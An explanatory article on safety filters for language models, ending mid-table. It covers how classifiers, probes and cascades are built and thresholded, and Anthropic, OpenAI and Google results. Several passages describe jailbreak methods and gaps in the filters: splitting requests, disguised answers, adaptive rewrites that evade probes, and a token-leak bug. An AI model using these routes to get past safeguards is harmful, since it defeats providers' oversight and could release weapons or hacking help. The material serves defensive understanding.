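# Input and output filters on language models: how they are designed, how strict they are, and how they differ by access tier

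## What filters are and where they sit

A filter on a language model is an automated check, separate from the model's own training, that can block, reroute or flag what a user sends or what the model writes back. It works like an email spam filter, which scores each message and hides some of them. Filters on language models are also called classifiers, guardrails, moderation or safeguards. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the main providers, they are themselves language models used only to classify text. An *input filter* checks what goes into the main model, an *output filter* checks what comes out, and an *exchange classifier* checks the answer together with the request that led to it.

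Up to four parties are involved in a request. The *provider* trained the model and runs it. The *developer* builds a product on the model by sending requests through the provider's API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another). Sometimes a *cloud platform*, such as Amazon Bedrock, sells the developer access to the model as part of its own service. The *end user* types the question, often without knowing which company's model will answer it. The provider's rules can still apply on a cloud platform. When Anthropic's filter stops a request on Bedrock, the response that AWS documents for its customers cites Anthropic's Usage Policy.

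### One request, from arrival to answer

A student asks a homework app why it is dangerous to mix bleach and ammonia, and the app passes the question to a provider's API. The details differ between providers, but the request can fail at roughly the following points.

The first check applies to the developer's account. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a developer whose traffic repeatedly reaches high risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If the traffic continues past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends that developer's access to GPT-5. So the student's harmless question can fail because of what other people typed into the same app last week. Developers can limit this risk by sending a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, which lets OpenAI block one person and leave the rest of the app running. OpenAI cannot currently reverse a block on an individual identifier.

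The account also determines the *access tier*, the class of customers who get a particular set of models and safeguards. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a programme in which approval for looser cyber safeguards applies to a particular organisation and project, so a developer cannot tell how a model will behave from its name alone.

The next checks are on the form of the request. Anthropic's API returns an ordinary 400 error when the input fails validation or a copyright check, and the request never reaches the model.

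Then the input filter runs. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the filters on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check every request and cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, uploaded files and web search results. A chemistry chapter attached to the student's question could therefore trigger a filter even if the student typed nothing suspicious. A filter of this kind typically gives the text a score and flags it if the score is above a *threshold*. If the bleach question scores 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5 (both numbers invented), it passes. If the filter had flagged the question, the provider could have stopped it, sent it to a less capable model (a *fallback*) or, as Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes, added instructions to the prompt to steer the answer.

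A filter can make two kinds of error. It can flag a harmless request, which is a *false positive*, or miss a harmful one, which is a *false negative*. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

The question then reaches the model itself. Its training included examples of requests to turn down, so it may reply with a sentence or two saying that it cannot help. The software does not distinguish this refusal from any other answer.

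If the model does answer, the output filter reads the text as it comes. Most chat products stream, which means they display an answer piece by piece while the model is still writing, and this makes the output filter awkward to place. Anthropic's filters can cut the stream in the middle, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* instructs developers to discard the incomplete text, so the student sees half an answer vanish. OpenAI may instead hold the stream back while it runs further checks, so the student sees a pause, and no text appears if the answer fails those checks.

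The developer may also run a filter on the app's own servers. OpenAI offers developers moderation scores with each generated answer, but when the answer is streamed, it sends them only after the full text has been generated. An app that streams answers and relies on those scores will have shown the student any flagged text before the scores arrive.

The last checks run after the answer has been sent. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025), which covers the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, describes offline monitors that review past traffic. They perform better than live filters because they have more time, but they cannot stop the answers they flag. Their results show how often the live filters missed harmful content and how often they flagged harmless content. Some misuse is visible only at this stage. An influence operation, for example, may consist of requests that each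 look innocent, so Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries account by account. The reviewers' findings can lead to a retrained filter or a closed account.

This last check depends on the provider having kept the logs. Some business customers have *zero data retention*, meaning the provider does not store their prompts and answers. For those customers, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious cyber requests, on top of the account-level limits that everybody faces, presumably because there is less to review afterwards.

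### A refusal is not a block

A *model refusal* is the model itself declining to help, whereas a *filter block* is a separate system stopping the request or the answer. The two look much alike to the user, and a good deal of published research does not separate them.

The word "refusal" can mean either a filter's block or a refusal that the model writes. When one of Anthropic's filters fires, the API returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", so a developer who watches only error rates will not notice it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes this from a refusal that the model writes, which arrives as standard text. But Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in Anthropic's *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, state that both carry the "refusal" stop reason, and point developers to a separate category field (cyber, biology and so on) to learn which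 filter acted. That field can be empty even when a filter was responsible. A developer can record the stop reason, the category and the text, but a few cases will remain ambiguous.

Other providers signal blocks differently. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that the API of the Chinese company DeepSeek often answered sensitive prompts with an error calling the request invalid, even though it was correctly formatted. GPT-4.1 refused only in ordinary sentences, so finding its refusals required a search for stock phrases. The refusal rate a study reports for a service therefore depends on whether it counts error codes or written refusals.

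*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) shows how much this can distort a result. It tested 25 models on 600 logic puzzles hidden in invented documents such as shipping records and hotel papers. The puzzles contained nothing dangerous, but a filter blocked 585 of Claude Fable 5.1's 600 attempts. On the 14 that got through, the model recovered the facts of the puzzle almost perfectly, scoring 0.91 to 1.00; over all 600 it scored 0.023. Those 14 are not a fair sample, but several were among the hardest in the set, and the low overall score plainly reflects the filter. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, answered all 600. Wording also mattered. Claude Opus 5 returned no answer to any of the 120 puzzles in formal notation, while many of the prose versions went through. Eisner marks the affected scores as lower bounds, which seems right.

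Scoring can also err in the other direction. *Harm or Humor* (2026), a benchmark of harmful jokes, distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the system, but counts each blocked or empty response as if the model had labelled the joke harmful. The model's score therefore includes judgements it didn't make, though the effect is small because blocks affected well under 1% of the samples.

Refusals and filters also differ in practice. After a refusal, a clearer explanation of the purpose may lead the model to answer, but a filter does not take part in the conversation. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, logged filter blocks separately because no further turn of the conversation could change them. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of an extra check does not by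 itself mean that the company has found a violation.

### Why training alone was not enough

Providers already train their models to refuse some requests. The main reason to add filters as well is the *jailbreak*, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. A jailbreak may use a role-play scenario, a very long prompt or oddly placed capital letters.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone blocked 14% of 10,000 jailbreak prompts the company generated. Adding input and output filters, trained on synthetic examples based on a list of rules, raised that to more than 95% and required 23.7% more compute. Anthropic was testing its own product against attacks it generated itself, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The public demonstration that followed was a harder test. The system held for five days before one team found a *universal jailbreak*,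 a single method that worked on all eight forbidden questions. Filters are worthwhile because they make attacks much harder, but they don't prevent all of them.

Another reason to use a filter is that providers can fix it quickly. When a provider discovers a new jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations of it and train the filter on those, without changing the main model. Anthropic aims to do this within days to weeks. The rules behind a filter are also easier to state and revise than a trained disposition. Anthropic's example is a rule that permits recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas.

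Filters can also differ by customer, which matters because much of the contested material is *dual use*, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Every customer of a model gets the refusals trained into it, but because a filter sits outside the model, the provider can relax it for a vaccine laboratory whose identity and purpose it has checked (*verified access*) while leaving it in place for everyone else.

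The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) draws the stronger conclusion that separate guardrails let the main model improve without regard to safety constraints. Providers have not gone that far, with good reason, since a model with no training to refuse depends entirely on its filters, and filters miss some harmful content. Anthropic kept its refusal training when it added filters.

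### From optional tool to condition of release

The early filters were optional tools for developers. In August 2022 OpenAI released its Moderation endpoint, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI improves its AI-powered content filter and makes it free to use* (2022) described as a major update to an existing free tool. A developer sent it a text, and it assessed whether the text was sexual, hateful or violent or promoted self-harm. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *New and improved content moderation tooling*, presented it as a way to save developers from building their own classifiers. Inworld, a company that makes virtual characters, used it to keep those characters suitable for their audiences. Developers decided whether to call the tool and what to do with the result.

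That tool still exists in improved form, and the application still decides how to use its scores. OpenAI describes them as signals for the application's own policy and warns against using them to block content automatically. The warning is sensible because a refusal to explain how to build a weapon can be flagged for discussing weapons.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters that monitored inputs and outputs in real time and blocked a narrow class of information about weapons. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed commitments, the company had undertaken not to deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without matching safeguards, which the policy graded in AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All earlier Claude models had shipped under ASL-2, which called for training the model to refuse harmful requests and for some automated detection of abuse. Anthropic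 used the filters to meet ASL-3, which required safeguards robust to persistent attempts at misuse. It had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these protections, but it could not rule that out, so it activated them as a precaution and reserved the right to remove them later. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model in the same family, under ASL-2.

The ASL-3 standard set out criteria such as layered defences, testing by people who try to break the system, and quick repair. It did not require a filter, but Anthropic chose to use one to meet several of these criteria. At launch the filters covered only biological weapons, so the student's question about bleach would have been far outside their scope. Anthropic also did not intend them to withhold single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

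With Opus 4, the decision to use a filter moved from developers to Anthropic, and developers could not switch the filter off without Anthropic's approval. OpenAI similarly added its own checks for hazardous information with GPT-5, and Anthropic extended the ASL-3 filters to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The filters' coverage has since widened from weapons to include hacking and, on some of Anthropic's models, commercial concerns such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning. By June 2026, the link between filters and release was explicit. Claude Fable 5 came with filters that Bricken and colleagues call "deliberately conservative", and with a fallback to an older model on biology and cybersecurity. They present this as a way to give customers the new model's abilities sooner in every other field.

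## Building the classifiers

Building a classifier starts with a written list of what it should block and what it should allow, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Anthropic's 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers includes the one the company used for chemical weapons. The list's harmful section covers acquiring, producing and dispersing the chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and evading the controls on their sale. The harmless section is far longer and includes explaining the properties of common household chemicals, so the classifier should allow the student's question about bleach and ammonia.

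The harmless half also lists building a gun, running a phishing scam and planning an assassination. Anthropic considers these harmful, but lists them there because this filter is meant to stop only chemical weapons. Flagging assassination plots as well would produce extra flags without stopping any chemical weapons. Other safeguards, such as the model's refusal training, have to deal with these other harms.

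Adding the examples generated from the harmless rules improved robustness to attacks by over 40%. They help because Anthropic compares classifiers at a fixed rate of false positives. A classifier that confuses kitchen chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a very high threshold to stay within that rate, so it misses attacks. Anthropic also reduced false positives by looking at which harmless topics an earlier version had flagged, adding those topics to the list and training again.

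### From rules to examples

A classifier learns from labelled examples, but real requests for help with nerve agents are rare, so Anthropic has a language model write the examples. It uses a "helpful-only" model, one trained to assist without refusing, because an ordinary model would refuse to write the harmful ones. The model first writes questions covering every category in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removes any refusals, since a refusal labelled as a harmful answer would teach the classifier that refusals are harmful.

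The next step is to vary the examples. Software translates them, paraphrases them, changes the instructions around them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. Each example keeps its original label. A harmless question about titration is still harmless in Portuguese and inside a role-play, and a classifier that isn't trained on such cases will learn to treat role-play itself as harmful. For the prototype, Anthropic also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones, then added ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations.

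Larger and more varied training sets improved the classifiers, but bad data made them worse. Anthropic left machine-invented attacks out of the training data for its later chemical-weapons system because the supposedly benign examples that came with them were too close to the forbidden categories and blurred their boundary.

### Training

Both of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers are language models with further training. The input classifier receives the whole conversation inside a fixed text that explains the task and ends with the unfinished sentence "The dialog was". Its score is the probability it assigns to a continuation that means "harmful". The output classifier has a small extra component that turns the model's internal state into a number at every token (a word or piece of a word). Anthropic found that completing the sentence was more accurate for both classifiers, but it chose the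 extra component for outputs because it made scoring an answer during streaming simpler.

Anthropic got better results building classifiers from a model that had only learned to predict text than from one already trained as an assistant. Its explanation is that assistant training instills broader notions of harm, such as treating every discussion of explosives as dangerous, which conflict with the narrower rules a classifier has to learn.

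Larger classifiers detected more attacks, and at a fixed level of robustness they usually made fewer mistakes on technical material. The second effect matters because mistakes are not spread evenly. Anthropic's classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. The model itself refused 3.6% of ordinary users' chemistry conversations, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Working chemists can therefore have a rather bad experience even when the flag rate over all traffic is low.

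### Rules learned in training, or read at run time

A classifier built this way has its rules fixed in its weights, so the provider has to generate new examples and retrain it to change a rule. The alternative is a model that receives the rules along with the text it checks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two such models, of 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that anyone can download and run. The developer writes a policy in ordinary prose, and the model reasons through it before giving a verdict. *CourtGuard* (2026) tested the smaller model with the policy placed where a developer's instructions normally go, and the prompt and answer under review placed together where the user's message normally goes. The model returned its reasoning separately from its verdict, so a reviewer can check which rule it applied.

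This makes rules quick to change. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that a new rule can be deployed in hours instead of weeks. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) also gives developers ready-made policies for young users. The homework app could take one of these and add its own rule against writing whole essays, which no provider is likely to train a classifier for.

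Guardrails that reason in writing are slower than other classifiers and sometimes less accurate. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that the model can be slow and expensive to run. *LPG* (2026) measured guardrails that reason in writing as more than ten times slower than the alternatives, too slow for live moderation. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation test, both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, ahead of GPT-5 with reasoning at 79.8%. They scored slightly below it on ToxicChat, another public test. Maginative reports that when OpenAI tested the larger model on several policies at once, it was right 46.3% of the time, against 43.2% for GPT-5. Although the larger model did better, a figure below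 half should probably worry a developer who plans to put a whole rulebook into one prompt.

In Anthropic's 2025 paper, classifiers trained from the small Claude 3.5 Haiku blocked more attacks than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with written instructions. They also caused fewer extra refusals and cost less. Both models date from 2024, and the gap may have narrowed since. In Google's more recent tests, described below, a Gemini model given only a prompt had the lowest overall error of any single classifier.

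Some designs are meant to combine both advantages. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model that gives a verdict immediately when it is confident and otherwise works through the policy rule by rule. *ConsisGuard* (2026), which also uses an explicit list of rules, warns that gaps and ambiguities in the list can still lead to wrong decisions.

A trained classifier still looks like the better choice for a narrow hazard with heavy traffic and determined attackers. A model that reads its policy suits rules that vary between products or change often, provided traffic is light enough that waiting for its decision is acceptable.

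### Scoring an unfinished answer

An input filter evaluates the whole request before the model answers, so it cannot take the answer into account. Li and Zhan (2026) argue in *Safe Responses Matter* that this limitation is the root cause of over-refusal in models that handle images as well as text. These models often respond to a harmful request with a refusal or a warning, which would be safe to show, but a filter that evaluates only the request blocks these responses along with the dangerous ones. Li and Zhan instead train a classifier on the model's internal states to predict whether its answer will be unsafe.

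When a product streams its answers, the output filter has to judge each answer before it is complete, because the user may read or copy text as soon as it appears. Holding the text back until the answer is complete would solve this but make the product feel slow. Anthropic's output classifier therefore updates its score at each token and stops the stream as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

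Each training example has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole answer. The classifier has to predict that label after each token, using the text so far. In use, a single high score ends the answer and a low score later does not reverse that, so it makes sense to train on the running maximum, the highest score so far, instead of the current score. But then the classifier learns only from the token that scored highest, which made training unstable. Anthropic began with the current score and shifted gradually to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

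Anthropic used the answers to 10,000 attacks to test how often harmful material gets out before the stream stops. When scoring complete answers, the system blocked 96.70% of the attacks. Anthropic then cut each answer stopped by the output classifier at the point where the score first crossed the threshold, and found that 117 of the fragments, or 1.17% of all attempts, already contained harmful material. Another 3.3% of attempts got through entirely, so late stops made up about a quarter of the system's failures.

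The software around the classifier can also let flagged text through. During human testing of the prototype, the classifier correctly flagged the model's answers to one participant, but a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after each flag, so the participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak.

### What the 2025 system achieved

Anthropic's paper covers two systems. Human attackers tested the first, a prototype designed to block content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a lower bound of about 3,200. None of the methods in their 113 reports got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model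 would give. Across all their attempts, the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions.

The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which makes this result less impressive, since a filter that refuses so much should be hard to beat. An improved version with the same weapons coverage cut the refusal rate to 1.74%, and it let fewer attacks succeed than the prototype had on a sample of the participants' prompts. But the participants had designed those prompts against the prototype, and nobody had tried to break the new version.

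The second system covered chemical weapons only. In the automated test already mentioned, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, by Anthropic's count. Refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. This low refusal rate was therefore measured on a different system from the one that people had attacked for thousands of hours. The public demonstration partly closed this gap. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on it, and three people got through all eight levels, in addition to the team with the universal jailbreak.

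The paper also uses a toy calculation to show why imperfect blocking could still be useful. Suppose making a weapon takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and someone with an unguarded model succeeds at each step 95% of the time. The chance of finishing is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. Now suppose a filter lets the person get full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest, where success falls to 50%. The average success per step is then 77%, and the chance of finishing is about two in a million. The chance is higher in real projects, since people notice mistakes and try again, and Anthropic presents the calculation only as an illustration. It does explain why the company pays for universal jailbreaks in particular, because one leaked answer still leaves 49 steps.

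### Reading the request and the answer together

Anthropic's 2026 paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, starts from two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could get a request past the input classifier by splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. They could also have the model answer in disguised language that only made sense alongside the question, which the output classifier did not have access to. Such tricks make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one technique and to 49% under another. This difference worried Anthropic because it suggests that attackers could find techniques that reduce answer quality less.

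The remedy was an exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier does, and then keeps scoring the prompt and answer together as the model generates the answer. Anthropic did not need to train a new classifier because its existing input classifier worked well in this role.

To compare the systems, Anthropic counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older pair of classifiers and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, about half the rate. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours of work to find. The exchange classifier had one such failure, which took 100 hours to find. Its rate is based on only two vulnerabilities, and the two systems guarded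 different Claude models, though Anthropic doubts that this made much difference. Still, one would expect a lower rate from a filter that has more information.

### Cascades

The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the pair it replaced. Anthropic reduced this with a *cascade*, in which a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier that uses more. The first classifier can wrongly flag exchanges quite often, because a flag only triggers the second check. Anthropic set it to catch the vast majority of known attacks and let it escalate about 10% of traffic.

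A cascade is risky because the second stage never checks what the first stage passes. In testing, this did not seem to make the system much less secure. Attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, though with substantial effort and automated tools.

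Together with newer models and better engineering, the cascade reduced the compute needed by a factor of 5.4. The first classifier was about a third of the size of the second. If checking an exchange takes one unit of compute at the first stage and three at the second, and ten of every 100 exchanges are escalated, then 100 exchanges take 100 units at the first stage and 30 at the second. The first stage accounts for 77% of the total, so any further saving had to come from there.

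### Probes

A *linear probe* requires about as little computation as a check can. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token in every layer. A probe multiplies these by a set of learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. Since the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds only this last step. In Anthropic's example, which uses two of Google's open models, a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the separate 4-billion-parameter Gemma as a classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. A separate classifier also has to process the whole prompt again, and prompts averaged over 19,000 tokens in Anthropic's 2025 sample from Claude.ai.

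A probe needs access to the model's internals, so a developer who uses a model only through an API cannot build one. It also works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, so a provider can expect to train a new probe for each new model.

A naive probe makes too many mistakes, because its score jumps about from token to token. Anthropic made two changes to the training. The first, smoothing, averages the scores over the most recent tokens:

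$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Here $z_t$ is the raw score at token $t$, where positive scores indicate harm, and $M$ is the number of tokens averaged, which Anthropic set to 16. Suppose one token scores 10 and the 15 before it score −2 each. Without smoothing, that one token would stop the answer. The average is −1.25, so the answer continues. An answer that contains weapons instructions should score high over many tokens in a row, which raises the average. In the deployed system, Anthropic uses a slightly different average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

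The second change deals with a problem in the labels. Imagine two answers that open with the same paragraph on the history of chemistry. One goes on to give a synthesis route, and the other doesn't. The label of the first is "harmful" throughout, including the history paragraph, so ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of fifty-fifty on a passage that is perfectly innocent. Anthropic instead weights the penalty at each token by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

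$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell(y,\bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

In this formula $y$ is the label of the whole exchange, $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores (Anthropic set it to 1). If three positions have smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3, the third receives 99.8% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the probe's high score is in the right place, and its low scores for the opening add almost nothing to the penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the probe incurs nearly the full penalty for its one confident false alarm. This is right because the false alarm would have cut off the answer in use.

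Either change helped alone, and both together worked best, beating the gradual shift to a running maximum that Anthropic had used in 2025. Using every layer of the model also helped. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the all-layer probe let roughly 1.4% of attacks succeed. That was nearly as good as a full classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

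The probe and the separate classifier made different mistakes. Their scores on attacks agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers did, so averaging the two scores caught attacks that either one alone would have missed.

### The 2026 system in numbers

In the final design, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange. If the score is above a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the decision is then based on a weighted sum of both scores, 55% probe and 45% classifier.

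Anthropic ran this system on real traffic during December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system records its decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system refused 0.05%, or about one refusal for every 110 escalations. Users in the other 109 cases would notice at most a slight delay. The refusal rate includes both correct and mistaken refusals, and the share that were correct is unknown.

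The following table gives Anthropic's figures for all four designs, with the cost of the 2025-style pair set at 100.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
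| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the most solid result here. If the older pair added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as the 2025 system did, then the new one adds less than 1%. This is a rough estimate, since Anthropic rebuilt the older pair for the comparison and the models differ.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. But at the old pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up only 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. That calculation wrongly treats the attempts as independent, and Anthropic also changed some of the questions and the rewards between rounds. It is safest to conclude that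 the system now needs far less compute and did not become easier to break.

The 2026 paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with a "refusal rate of 0.38%" for the 2025 system, but in the 2025 paper that figure is the *increase* over the unguarded model. It is fairer to use the 0.073% listed for the older design in the table, which means refusals fell by about a third rather than seven-eighths. Refusals rose slightly from the two-stage cascade to the probe system, which seems acceptable given that the probe system uses an eighth of the compute.

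### OpenAI's and Google's versions

OpenAI's monitoring for biology also has two stages. According to the GPT-5 system card, as quoted in Anthropic's 2026 paper, the first is a fast classifier that determines whether the content relates to biology. If it does, a second check runs, which takes more compute. Anthropic's first stage instead screens for attempts to extract harmful material, whatever their apparent topic.

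A request's topic is easier to judge than its danger, so OpenAI's first stage should rarely miss a plainly worded request. But it also sends harmless questions, such as biology homework, to the second stage, so more popular subjects require more compute. A request that hides its topic from the first stage would never reach the second. The second stage can use a lot of compute. TechInformed reports that gpt-oss-safeguard builds on an internal OpenAI model called Safety Reasoner, and Maginative reports that such reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in recent launches. That figure covers much more than weapons, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's figures.

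Google's published work concerns hacking, which is a harder subject in one respect, because an attacker's request and a defender's can be nearly identical. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect harmful requests. Their work informed the probes Google has since put into Gemini. These studies cover only input, so a probe checks each request once, before the model has written anything.

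The main obstacle was length. A probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt works on a short question, but it missed 99% of attacks when the researchers placed the same kind of question among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code, because the harmless tokens diluted the average. Using the highest score instead fixes this but causes false alarms, since something in a million tokens will usually look suspicious. One such probe missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The researchers settled on a compromise close to Anthropic's smoothing. Their probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. Trained only on short prompts, it missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Training an earlier design directly on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

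Google's cascade also differs from Anthropic's in when it can block. Anthropic's probe can clear an exchange on its own, but blocking one requires a second check. The Google cascade, which Kramár and colleagues studied, uses two thresholds. It lets a prompt through if the score is low, blocks it immediately if the score is high, and sends it to a full language model only if the score falls in between. Such a cascade made fewer errors than using Gemini 2.5 Flash to check everything, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. The error total is weighted. In setting their thresholds, the researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a legitimate security question. A provider that weighted these errors differently could get a different ranking from the same data.

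The probes were much weaker against people who adapt to the filter. When a language model rewrote attacks to disguise their purpose, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They suggest combining probes with measures that apply to the user's whole account.

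## Setting the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the provider has to decide how high that score must be before the filter blocks anything. One way is to assign a penalty to each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest expected penalty.

Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $C_{FP}$ the cost of blocking a harmless request (a false positive) and $C_{FN}$ the cost of letting a harmful one through (a false negative). Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Allowing is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is $p\,C_{FN}$. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

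$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If missing a harmful request is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block any request that is more than 50% likely to be harmful. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should block above 10%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for classifiers in general and points out that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. By the same reasoning, a filter can be right to block a request that is probably harmless.

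It is often easier to work with odds, because they separate what the provider knows about the user from what it learns from the request. Let $b$ be the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful before anyone reads them. Let $L$ be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier this request is to come from an attacker than from a legitimate user. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the request is harmful are the base-rate odds multiplied by $L$, so the filter should block when

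$$L \cdot \frac{b}{1-b} > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}$$

The classifier estimates $L$. The base rate depends on who has access, and the harm from a wrong decision depends on what the model can do and what a blocked user gets instead.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. A filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's 2026 system refused. It flags 9.5 harmful requests on average and 500 harmless ones, so about 98% of its flags are false. (All the numbers in this example and the next are invented for illustration.)

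If the filter caught all 10 harmful requests, the share of correct flags would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 3.7%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about software that detects computer break-ins. Axelsson imagined a site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop paying attention to them. He admitted that his base rates were subjective, but the result holds for any rare attack.

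When a filter blocks automatically, whether 500 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm they do compared with misses. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter prevents 9,500 units of harm and causes 500, so it is well worthwhile. The false alarms are a bigger problem if a human reviewer has to read all 510 flagged requests, because reviewers get tired.

A filter can be far better than none on average and still have a threshold that is too strict. Suppose that raising the threshold slightly would let through 300 of the 500 harmless requests it blocks, along with an extra 0.2 harmful ones on average. The provider should make that change, because it removes 300 units of loss and adds only 200. The right threshold depends on the probability of harm among the requests closest to it.

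### The same request in two access tiers

The next example is a single request that is 50 times more likely to come from an attacker than from a legitimate user. If a miss is still 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the blocking threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

On the public service, 1 request in 10,000 comes from an attacker. The probability that this particular request does is about 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%, so the filter should block it. Among verified users, only 1 request in 1,000,000 comes from an attacker, so the probability for the same request falls to about 0.005% and the filter should allow it. This is the reasoning behind programmes that give verified users looser filters.

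Stolen accounts can reverse the result. Suppose there are 10,000 verified accounts, each sending the same number of requests, and an attacker takes over one of them. About 1 request in 10,000 then comes from an attacker, as on the public service, and blocking is again the better choice. The table gives the expected losses in units of one false alarm.

| Users | Requests from attackers | Probability that this request is harmful | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cheaper choice |
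|---|---|---|---|---|---|
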